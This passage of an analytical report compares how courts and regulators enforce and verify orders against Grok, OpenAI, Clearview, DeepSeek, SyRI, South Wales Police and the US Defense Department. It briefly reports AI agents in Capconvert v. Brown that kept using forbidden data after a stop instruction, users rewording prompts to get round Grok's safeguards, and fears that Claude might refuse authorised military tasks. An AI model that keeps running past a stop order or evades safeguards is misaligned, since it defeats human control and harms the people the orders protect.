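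X has fought other Dutch orders. Swissinfo's *Un tribunal neerlandés obliga a X a revelar uso de datos* describes the case of Danny Mekic, a privacy expert who asked X for his personal data after the company restricted his account in 2023. X refused to give him full access, citing trade secrets. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely upheld an earlier ruling in his favour, with an uncapped penalty of €4,000 a day.

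In the Grok case, no claim for penalties, payment or written confirmation is publicly known. No one has publicly linked a change in Grok to the order, and no published test of Grok's compliance is known. The January restrictions came before the order, so they cannot be evidence that it worked.

Offlimits has a good reason to claim any penalty it can prove, because the money would go to the foundation and Hoving wants to spend it on future lawsuits. The lack of a known claim is therefore weak evidence that Offlimits has not found a clear breach. But the foundation may have stopped testing, negotiated privately or decided that its evidence would not survive a challenge. It may also doubt that it could collect the money from the American defendants.

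Offlimits could lose penalties by waiting, because under the Dutch code the right to each penalty normally expires six months after the penalty falls due, unless the claimant takes formal steps to preserve it. By early December, Offlimits could have lost any penalties it was owed for April and May.

A similar dispute continues in Britain, where Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The Dutch order could not have resolved her complaint because it does not protect people who live in Britain.

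### Proving that Grok broke the order

In March, the judge granted the order partly because the companies had not dispelled reasonable doubt about their safeguards. Such doubt would probably help them in a dispute over penalties. Under Dutch law, Offlimits can start collecting penalties under the original judgment without suing again, but if the companies ask a court to stop the collection, Offlimits would normally have to prove the breach.

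Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) quotes Hoving as saying that the burden is on the company. This fairly describes the duty to prevent the images, but it leaves open who must prove that Grok made one.

After meeting Offlimits on 9 March, the companies asked which account and tool it had used in its tests, and for the exact prompts, dates and results. A court would need much the same information to decide whether Grok had breached the order. Hoving objected because he thought that a company should assess the risks before releasing a product, and that changing how Grok responds to particular commands would not solve the problem. His concern is reasonable, because if xAI blocks only the wording in Offlimits' report, Grok will pass a repeat of the test but may still comply with the same request in other words.

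Grok's output can also vary when the wording of a request stays the same. Suppose that Grok produces the image for one prohibited request in 200. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure (0.995^100), and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. If users make 5,000 such requests a day, Grok will produce about 25 prohibited images daily. A company test that finds no failures is therefore poor evidence of compliance unless it includes many attempts with varied wording. A single well-documented failure, however, can prove a breach for that day.

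Testing also raises legal and ethical problems. Offlimits could use photographs of Dutch volunteers, but xAI might answer that the volunteers consented, so the resulting images aren't forbidden. Offlimits could reply that Grok had no information about the consent and would have made the images without it. The judge accepted a similar argument in March, but only provisionally. Using a photograph of someone who hasn't agreed would harm the kind of person the order protects. A tester who tries to generate child sexual abuse material may also commit a crime.

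xAI could look for breaches in its own records without generating anything new, provided that it keeps users' prompts and Grok's outputs. The order does not require it to give those records to Offlimits or an independent expert. It requires a written explanation of how xAI has complied, which the company could write without disclosing a single failure.

xAI probably could not excuse a breach by showing that a clever user got round Grok's safeguards. Its lawyers had told the judge that some users will always do so, and the judge still issued a ban with no exception for such cases. The Dutch code lets a court reduce or cancel a penalty when compliance is impossible, so xAI could raise the argument again. But compliance is possible, because xAI could stop Grok from editing photographs of people altogether, although that would be commercially unattractive and would block many harmless uses.

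### OpenAI and the blocked account

A California judge imposed a much narrower duty on OpenAI in April 2026. A woman had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order on 13 April requiring OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. OpenAI also had to give his chat logs to the woman's lawyers by 17 April.

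OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day before she sued, and said it did so when it first learned of the situation. She disputes this. Her complaint alleges that she had previously reported the abuse, and that OpenAI's automated system had deactivated the account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". It also alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety team decided the next day that the deactivation was a mistake.

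If that is true, she had good reason not to rely on a voluntary suspension. The restraining order barred OpenAI from lifting the suspension while the order lasted. To comply, the company only had to leave a setting unchanged, and its records could show whether anyone had changed it. The woman's lawyers could also see whether the chat logs arrived on time.

Locking the account might still protect her only to a limited extent. The man could try to open another account or use a different chatbot, and the reported terms of the order mention neither. OpenAI could therefore comply fully with the order's terms without preventing the threats that led to the case.

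### AI agents that kept running

In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a trade secrets case, the court had to decide whether a person breaches an order when his AI agents keep working. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of secretly building a competitor, Signyl. It obtained a temporary restraining order that barred Brown and Signyl from using its information or any AI agents they had developed, trained or prompted with that information.

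Brown admitted that his agents continued to use Capconvert's information after the order. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), he said that he had told an agent to stop working and disable its scheduled jobs, but that a background process had kept running.

On 28 July 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California found that Brown and Signyl had violated the order. The judge held that Brown had a duty not to use these agents, so he could not separate their activity from his own. Brown also argued that he was a layman, but nothing showed that he had asked a technical expert whether his instructions would work. The court ordered the defendants to explain why it should not hold them in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices. Faegre Drinker's August account mentions no sanction.

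Capconvert could prove a breach more easily than Offlimits could, because its order prohibited any use of the agents. It did not have to show that an agent had produced a particular forbidden result. It also had an expert's opinion that AI assistants still had access to its information, and Brown then admitted that the assistants had used it. Without that admission, the case might have depended on the device he allegedly did not want examined.

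### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order was intended to preserve evidence for the lawsuit, not to make ChatGPT safer.

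OpenAI objected that the order forced it to keep conversations users had chosen to delete. It told users that, while it challenged the order, it was storing the data separately and only a small legal and security team could access it. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge in June. The parties later agreed that the general duty to preserve new logs would end on 26 September 2025, and Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

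Outsiders could not watch OpenAI's servers to check that it deleted nothing. But the publishers could ask for samples of the logs during the lawsuit, and an unexplained gap could expose OpenAI to sanctions for losing evidence. The order shows that a court can make a company preserve records that would help prove a breach by a chatbot, but it also reduced privacy for millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

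### Which orders were easy to verify

| Duty | What would show a breach | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one ChatGPT account locked | A change in the account's status | OpenAI; a court with access to its records |
| Hand over the man's chat logs | No logs by 17 April | The woman's lawyers |
| Stop using agents built with Capconvert's information | Agent activity after the order | Brown; an expert with access to his systems |
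| Preserve ChatGPT logs | Missing logs | OpenAI; the publishers, from samples |
| Stop Grok from making forbidden images | One forbidden image | xAI, from its records; users and testers, by chance |

The delivery of the chat logs was the easiest to verify because the party that wanted them would receive them. The locked account was almost as easy to verify because it involved one setting on one account. The duties concerning Capconvert's information and the ChatGPT logs were harder for outsiders to check, but each left records that an expert could examine. In the Grok case, xAI must prevent a forbidden result for any request from any user, however it is worded, so even a large number of refusals cannot prove compliance.

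The Amsterdam order also requires X Corp. and XIUC to remove Grok from X, but only while Grok breaches the bans on images. Any user could see whether Grok had been removed, but somebody must first prove the breach.

A judge could make this kind of order easier to verify by requiring the company to switch off a named function, such as editing photographs of people. Testers could check that in a few minutes. But the company might offer the same capability under another name. The judge could keep the broader ban on the images themselves, which would still cover the renamed function, and require regular tests by an independent expert with access to the company's records. The court would then have to decide how many failures to allow before the company owes a penalty.

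## Clearview AI and DeepSeek: companies outside the regulator's territory

Offlimits may have trouble collecting penalties from xAI in the United States, but xAI did send lawyers to the Amsterdam court. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, did not appeal when data protection authorities in four EU countries fined it nearly €100 million in total. It maintains that European law doesn't apply to it and is not known to have paid any of the fines. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a similar argument to Italy's data protection authority but later made binding commitments to another Italian regulator.

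### Clearview's database and the European orders

Clearview's software copies images of faces from public web pages. Algorithms then turn each face into a set of numbers that describe it, according to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). A client uploads a photograph, and the system returns the most similar faces and related data. A person can be in the database without being a suspect or ever having heard of the company.

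Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. Clearview's lawyer told a British court in October 2026 that all 236 of its clients are police, military or other law enforcement and security bodies, as Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports.

| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Duty | Known result |
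|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data | Unpaid and not deleted as of April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it holds | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | No known payment or deletion |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting without a legal basis; delete within two months | No proof of compliance; further penalty of €5.2 million |
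| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations | No known payment or deletion |

France's authority, the CNIL, made the most persistent attempt to force compliance. Clearview did not address the CNIL's formal notice within the two months allowed, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. The CNIL then fined the company €20 million, gave it another two months to comply, and threatened a further €100,000 for each day after that.

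Clearview sent no proof of compliance, according to *Facial recognition*, a notice on the website of the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate their work. On 13 April 2023, the CNIL imposed the penalty of €5.2 million, which equals 52 days at the daily rate. Clearview had already ignored a €20 million fine, so it had little reason to respond to a smaller one.

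The most direct evidence that Clearview changed nothing comes from Italy. Biometric Update reported in April 2025 that the Italian fine was unpaid and the data remained on Clearview's servers. Elsewhere, outsiders can't inspect the database, so the company may have deleted some photos, but it has given no sign that it intends to. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, it called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable".

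The Dutch authority announced its decision in September 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million in further penalties if the violations continued. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* quotes the authority as saying that Clearview had filed no objection and therefore could not appeal. The company thereby gave up its chance to have a Dutch court consider its argument about jurisdiction.

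### Clearview's argument in the British courts

Clearview did appeal in Britain. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside the EU, and Britain kept an equivalent rule when it left. Clearview argues that it only collects and organises images, and that the rule covers only companies that do the monitoring themselves. It also argues that the law does not cover services to foreign governments.

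The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the British data protection regulator (the ICO), ruled for Clearview in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal thought the law could apply to a company in the United States but did not cover this kind of activity, so the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the order to stop.

The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. It held that a company can monitor people by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone may later use to profile them, even if no human is watching. It held that the law also covers a company if its processing relates to monitoring by somebody else, so Clearview could not avoid it by leaving the searches to its clients. Finally, it held that the exemption for state activities covers only matters over which EU member states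 kept control. A private supplier can't claim the exemption just because its customers are government agencies.

The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing of Clearview's challenge on 19 October 2026, and no judgment is publicly known. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the arguments from a filing by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO. According to the group, Clearview must first show that it does not monitor anyone itself, because it claims no state exemption for its own activities. It must then show either that its processing is unrelated to its clients' monitoring or that serving foreign states puts that processing outside the law's scope.

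Clearview's position is a serious one, and one tribunal accepted part of it. Either outcome would be awkward. If Clearview wins, a company could build a tool for identifying British residents and sell it to foreign police without being subject to British data protection law. If the ICO wins, a British regulator could restrict a tool that an American company supplies to American police.

Even if the ICO wins, Clearview may not have to pay soon. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) notes that the First-tier Tribunal must still decide Clearview's substantive objections to the fine and the order. British law does not let the ICO collect a fine while an appeal is pending, so leaving the British fine unpaid is not disobedience, unlike leaving the French one unpaid.

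### Why a fine is hard to collect abroad

An authority can normally collect an unpaid fine by seizing money or property within its own country. Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the EU, according to the investigative outlet Solomon (2025). A European authority would therefore need help from an American court.

American courts often enforce foreign judgments, but they generally refuse to collect another government's taxes, fines or penalties. Privacy lawyers call this the "revenue rule". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, its application depends on whether a judgment compensates individuals or punishes the defendant. GDPR fines are meant to punish and deter. The law firm Wyrick Robbins thinks an American court might, however, enforce a European judgment that compensates people whose data a company misused.

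Suppose a French court ordered Clearview to pay a woman €1,000 for using her photographs. She might have a better chance of collecting it in the United States than the French state has of collecting €25.2 million. But an American lawsuit would cost her far more than €1,000, so this route makes sense only if many people sue together.

Data protection authorities have looked for other ways to collect fines. Six years after the GDPR began to apply, a report for the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2024), examined their legal options in the United States. It used the example of a Dutch fine on an American company that had not appointed a representative in the EU.

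Italy has not managed to notify Clearview officially. In April 2025, three years after the fine, data protection commissioner Guido Scorza said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to do so, and suggested that an American judge might then order the company to cooperate. The revenue rule makes it unlikely that a judge would enforce the fine. The deletion order may stand a better chance because it doesn't involve paying a foreign government, but no American court is known to have enforced a European deletion order against Clearview.

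### Managers, criminal complaints and users

The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. According to NL Times, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know about a violation and have the authority to stop it but don't. No such fine is publicly known.

In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. EU countries can make some GDPR breaches criminal offences, and Austria has done so. Prosecutors can use cross-border procedures that data protection authorities don't have, and a conviction could lead to prison. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and no prosecutor is known to have charged anyone. Noyb says the managers would be most at risk if they travelled to Europe. They could reduce that risk by staying away, which need not affect Clearview's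 American business.

Dutch organisations that use Clearview are easier for the Dutch authority to reach than Clearview itself, because the authority can inspect them and collect fines from them without help from Clearview or an American court. Wolfsen declared that using Clearview was illegal in the Netherlands, and the authority warned companies that work with Clearview of "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024).

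A ban on Dutch users protects people in the Netherlands from searches by local organisations, but an American agency can still search for their faces. The ban may also reduce the authority's influence over Clearview, because a company that can't win Dutch customers has less to lose by ignoring the Dutch order.

### DeepSeek and two Italian regulators

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the DeepSeek chatbot in January 2025. According to its privacy notice, DeepSeek stored users' data in China. The company replied that the GDPR did not apply to it, and IAPP reports that Scorza thought the Garante could do little more. He called decisions that an authority can't enforce "completely useless".

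In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, began its own investigation of DeepSeek. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the AGCM alleged that DeepSeek did not disclose the risk of "hallucinations", which are false or misleading statements that a chatbot presents as fact, on its homepage or its registration and login pages. The AGCM thought users needed this information to decide whether to use the service.

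DeepSeek argued that no AI company can eliminate hallucinations. It also said it was already taking sufficient care by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. The AGCM could accept this and still ask for better warnings, because users should know about a risk that can't be avoided.

Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the AGCM announced the end of the case on 5 January 2026, in return for binding commitments. The AGCM described them in a press release on 30 April, AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), together with similar agreements with the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of the chatbot Nova AI. DeepSeek agreed to:

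- show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window;
- warn people before they register that its answers may be unreliable and need checking;
- invest in technology to reduce hallucinations.

The AGCM found no infringement and imposed no fine. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines. That period would have ended on 5 May if counted from the January announcement, or on 28 August if counted from the April press release. Both dates have passed, and no fine for breaking the commitments has been publicly reported.

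According to the press release, permanent warnings "have been added". The AGCM may have checked the chatbot or relied on the companies' account, and it has not announced a follow-up inspection. Anyone in Italy who can open DeepSeek can check the warning in a minute. The promise to invest is much harder to check, because the press release gives no amount, deadline or target for reducing errors.

### Why DeepSeek agreed and Clearview refused

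The most obvious difference between the two companies is their interest in the European market, but that can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek offers a chatbot to the general public, so it has some reason to care about Italian users, but it had the same reason when it rejected the Garante's authority. Clearview sells to security agencies and says the clients at issue in the British case are foreign.

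The two Italian regulators also asked for very different things. Adding a warning to a website takes little effort, and it left DeepSeek free to keep running its chatbot much as before. Obeying the Garante could have required changes to how the company handles personal data, and would have undermined its claim that the GDPR doesn't bind it. Conceding in Italy that the GDPR applies could also have helped regulators in other EU countries.

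The AGCM's approach probably also helped, because DeepSeek could settle without admitting a violation or paying a fine. But one company's dealings with two regulators are too little evidence to tell whether the settlement terms or the cheap remedy mattered more. The AGCM would learn more if it offered DeepSeek the same terms for an expensive remedy.

Clearview's conduct in North America gives some evidence on the role of cost. In 2021, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to stop collecting residents' images and delete those it had. Clearview answered that it couldn't exclude the province from its web searches or remove every British Columbian from its database. The province's Court of Appeal rejected Clearview's challenge on 18 February 2026. *Beyond BC* (Feltrin, 2026) explains that the province's privacy law can apply to a foreign company even after it stops doing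 business there.

Justice Karen Horsman pointed out that after a lawsuit in Illinois, Clearview had stopped collecting images of the state's residents and blocked clients from searching those residents' data, according to Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law*. She saw no reason why it could not do the same for British Columbia.

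The comparison weakens Clearview's claim that it can't separate people by where they live, and makes cost a less convincing explanation for its refusal in Europe, although blocking searches is easier than finding and deleting every photograph. An American court can enforce its orders against Clearview without another country's help, whereas the CNIL could only add €5.2 million to a fine that the company had already ignored.

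## Court rulings against governments on AI

Clearview could ignore the French fines because it appears to have no property in France to seize. A government can't escape its own courts that way, but unlike Clearview, it can change the law or rely on a different one. After losing a case, a government might stop the practice. It might rewrite its policies and assessments to correct the defects on paper, then carry on. Or it might rebuild the practice under another legal basis, which can be lawful. A government can therefore obey a ruling without giving much lasting protection to the people who sued.

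### The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies pooled their records on people's work, housing, debts and benefits, and software compared them with a risk model to select people for investigation. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014 and that four local authorities had used it.

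Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the Dutch state over its SyRI legislation. The Hague District Court ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020, according to its *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. Article 8 of the convention protects private and family life, and a state may interfere with it only as far as necessary for a legitimate purpose. The court accepted that fighting fraud was such a purpose but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

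Secrecy was the main problem. The government would not disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, so outsiders could not check whether the system was biased against the poor neighbourhoods where authorities had used it. People also had no right to be told that SyRI had processed their data, which made it hard to contest a result.

The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding force, which left the government without a legal basis for using the system. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* describes this as an order to stop using SyRI, which in practice is much the same thing. But the ruling was narrow and did not forbid other kinds of risk scoring or data sharing. The legal blog Rechtenadvies (2020) quotes the court as finding a breach only "insofar as" the legislation concerned the deployment of SyRI, and warns readers not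 to expect too much from the ruling.

The government did not appeal. It complied with the ruling within three months, giving up SyRI by the end of April 2020 without a fine or a second lawsuit.

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with its own algorithm until 2021, more than a year after the SyRI judgment. In December 2022, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports alleged that officials had kept using a slightly adapted form of SyRI in some poor neighbourhoods. The ruling may not have covered this if officials compared records without a secret risk model, although residents would have noticed little difference.

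Parliament also created a new legal basis for combining data. In the same month that it gave up SyRI, the government submitted a bill on data processing by partnerships (WGS, from its Dutch initials), which opponents called "Super SyRI". The bill passed the lower house in December 2020 and the Senate in June 2024, and took effect in March 2025. The act lets four kinds of partnership between public bodies, some with private members, share and analyse personal data for purposes such as fighting organised and financial crime.

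The WGS is only partly a replacement for SyRI. Ministries had started work on it before the judgment, it isn't mainly about welfare, and it contains safeguards that SyRI lacked, including committees that advise on whether the processing is lawful. But it allows authorities to combine data on a large scale and look for suspicious patterns. A court would still have to decide whether its safeguards satisfy Article 8, because the 2020 judgment settled that question only for SyRI.

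### Live facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the system, AFR Locate, extracted faces from a live camera feed and automatically compared them with a watchlist. If it found a possible match, an officer looked at the two images and decided whether to stop the person. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, objected that the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest.

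Bridges lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on 11 August 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The judges accepted three of his five grounds, according to *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), by the barristers' chambers Deka Chambers.

| Defect | What the police had done |
|---|---|
| Too much discretion | Their policies did not adequately limit whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras |
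| Inadequate impact assessment | They wrote their data protection assessment on the mistaken basis that the system did not infringe Article 8 |
| Breach of the equality duty | They never took reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex |

The court found that the police had failed to check whether the software was biased, partly because the manufacturer kept details of its training data confidential. It did not find that the software was biased. It also rejected Bridges' argument that scanning him had been disproportionate (SCL, *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate*, 2020). The police therefore had reason to think they could continue if they fixed the other problems.

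The judges granted only a declaration that the past use was unlawful. They did not ban the technology, order a particular test or set a date for new policies. Tomlinson (2020), in *Police use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, thought the case was especially important because police forces might otherwise have used the technology nationally with no limits on officers' discretion.

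South Wales Police did not appeal and paused live use. Much of the correction took more than a year. The government's revised code on surveillance cameras took effect in January 2022, and the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance two months later. The guidance requires forces to have criteria for watchlists and locations. It covers suspects, wanted people and missing people at risk, and can also cover some victims and witnesses, so forces that follow it still have considerable discretion.

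New written policies could fix the first two defects, but the equality duty required evidence about the software itself. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, a public measurement institute, which published its results in 2023. The laboratory measured how often the system recognised volunteers on a watchlist, how often it raised false alerts, and whether either rate varied by sex, age or ethnicity.

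At the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of the people it was supposed to find. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 passers-by, so officers could expect about five false alerts on a busy day when 30,000 people walked past the cameras. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at this setting, but at lower settings the system wrongly flagged Black people more often.

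A police force can therefore make a fair system unfair by changing a setting. The test also recorded few false alerts at the recommended setting, which made a real difference between groups harder to detect. Even so, the test is much better evidence than the police had in 2020. South Wales Police was using live facial recognition again by 2023.

Independent audits have reached different conclusions because they measured different things. In October 2022, researchers at the University of Cambridge scored three British police deployments, two in South Wales, on legal standards, technical reliability, human decision-making and oversight. All three failed. The researchers relied heavily on published documents, so a force could lose marks for not publishing a safeguard it had. In August 2025, the ICO audited South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police and reported a high level of assurance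 that their procedures complied with data protection law, which is a narrower question than whether police should scan crowds at all.

Another test shows why the equality duty has to be a continuing one. In December 2025, the Home Office published the laboratory's results for a different tool, which police forces had been using for years to search the Police National Database for a face from a recorded image. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. These figures don't apply to live cameras.

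In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated law for police facial recognition. The following month, before the consultation closed, ministers announced plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Police forces have to rely on their general powers, data protection and equality law, and their own policies unless Parliament passes such a law. The Court of Appeal did not object in principle to this combination of rules, only to the gaps that South Wales Police had left in it.

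### Anthropic and the US defense department

In the third case, Anthropic wanted stricter limits on AI than its customer, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's contract terms barred the department from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused.

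On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. His department formalised the label in two letters, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). The letters had the same date but relied on different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court.

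| | The two announcements and the section 3252 letter | The section 4713 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

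The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from applying the president's directive or keeping any instruction based on it. It also barred the Defense Department from applying Hegseth's directive or the section 3252 designation. By 6 April, the government had to describe its steps in a status report and certify that it was complying. Federal agencies missed the deadline for their own AI safeguards that same week, but no judge had required them to report on or certify their compliance.

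Judge Rita Lin objected to measures that seemed designed to punish the company. The order did not require anyone to use Claude, and she had accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as saying that it "could just stop using Claude".

The government reported that it had complied with the injunction. According to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), the Defense Department sent a memorandum to its senior leaders on 2 April, and other agencies gave their staff copies of the injunction. The report also said that the department would continue moving to other AI providers. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, withdrew its ban and restored Anthropic's models to its services (GSA,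 2026).

The government wrote the status report itself, but Anthropic was watching and had every reason to tell the judge about a breach. In August the judge wrote that the government had complied for more than five months, which is fairly strong evidence that it obeyed the order.

Her final ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The government's written case was a four-page memorandum in which an official warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model after delivering it. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

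The government answered that it no longer trusted Anthropic, that the company might secretly change a model before delivery, and that it would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had never spoken publicly. Lin did not accept that the government had proved this. She also found that the department had skipped required steps, including a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

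National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes the resulting order. Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and nine agencies' orders carrying out the president's directive. She also made the injunction permanent and kept the power to enforce it. The government had 60 days to appeal, but an appeal would not by itself suspend the injunction.

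None of this removed the second designation. After the March injunction, Breaking Defense (2026) reported a Pentagon official's claim that the ban still stood. This was wrong about the ban as a whole, but the section 4713 letter did remain in force. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the letter. It reasoned that Anthropic's likely losses were mainly financial, while the government was buying technology during a military conflict (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). Contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the military.

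On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that this statute doesn't require a bad motive, because its definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department's spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" its position. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

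On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

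The department had sent both letters three weeks before the injunction, so it did not invent the second legal basis to get round it. But the effect on military work is similar. Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies, and contractors can use Claude for other customers, while the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. The San Francisco judgment protected most of Anthropic's business but did not restore its relationship with the Defense Department.

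### Why courts seldom fine governments

No court fined a government in these three cases, partly because no disobedience was proven. The Dutch government and South Wales Police accepted the rulings against them, and the US government told Lin that it was following her order.

Fines are also an awkward punishment for a public body, because taxpayers provide the money and the officials who disobeyed usually lose nothing. If a court fined a police force £1 million for unlawful scanning, the force might have to cut an unrelated service. A government department may also find it easier to pay than to change. Dutch courts have made the immigration service pay tens of millions of euros for late asylum decisions, but long delays have continued.

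The law also makes court orders against the United States government harder to enforce. Sovereign immunity protects the federal government from many claims for money, and lawyers disagree about whether it also blocks fines for contempt. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, so a judge who wanted to punish the executive would need its help. In a 2018 review of federal contempt cases against agencies, Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that judges were willing to declare agencies in contempt, but that higher courts almost always stopped them from imposing sanctions.

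British courts have also been reluctant to penalise the government. In *M v Home Office* (1993), the country's highest court held that a minister could be in contempt, but it imposed no penalty beyond the finding itself and left any further consequences to Parliament. The EU's infringement procedure is a partial exception, because it can end in a fine for a member state.

Courts mostly use tools other than fines. A declaration can remove the legal basis for a system, as it did with SyRI. An order cancelling a decision takes effect without any official having to act. An injunction can require officials to withdraw instructions and certify that they have done so. An official who signs a false certificate risks personal consequences, whereas a fine would fall on the department. The judge can also keep the case open so that the winning side can report a breach without starting a new lawsuit.

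These tools work best against the particular rule or decision that the court has examined. Lin cancelled the designation and also granted an injunction, partly because cancellation alone would not prevent new retaliation. If officials punished Anthropic for its speech under another statute, the company could ask her to enforce the injunction. It would have to prove the motive again, which could be harder because officials would probably be more careful about what they posted online.

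## What predicts the gap between obligation and delivery

The US government obeyed an injunction protecting Anthropic within two weeks, while Clearview has shown no sign of obeying a French order from 2022. Both orders were clear, so clarity alone can't explain who complies. The table rates every case on six features. "Cost" includes money, lost business and legal risk. "Capacity" means the staff, skills and legal power to comply. "Reach" means the enforcer's ability to impose consequences where the party has something to lose.

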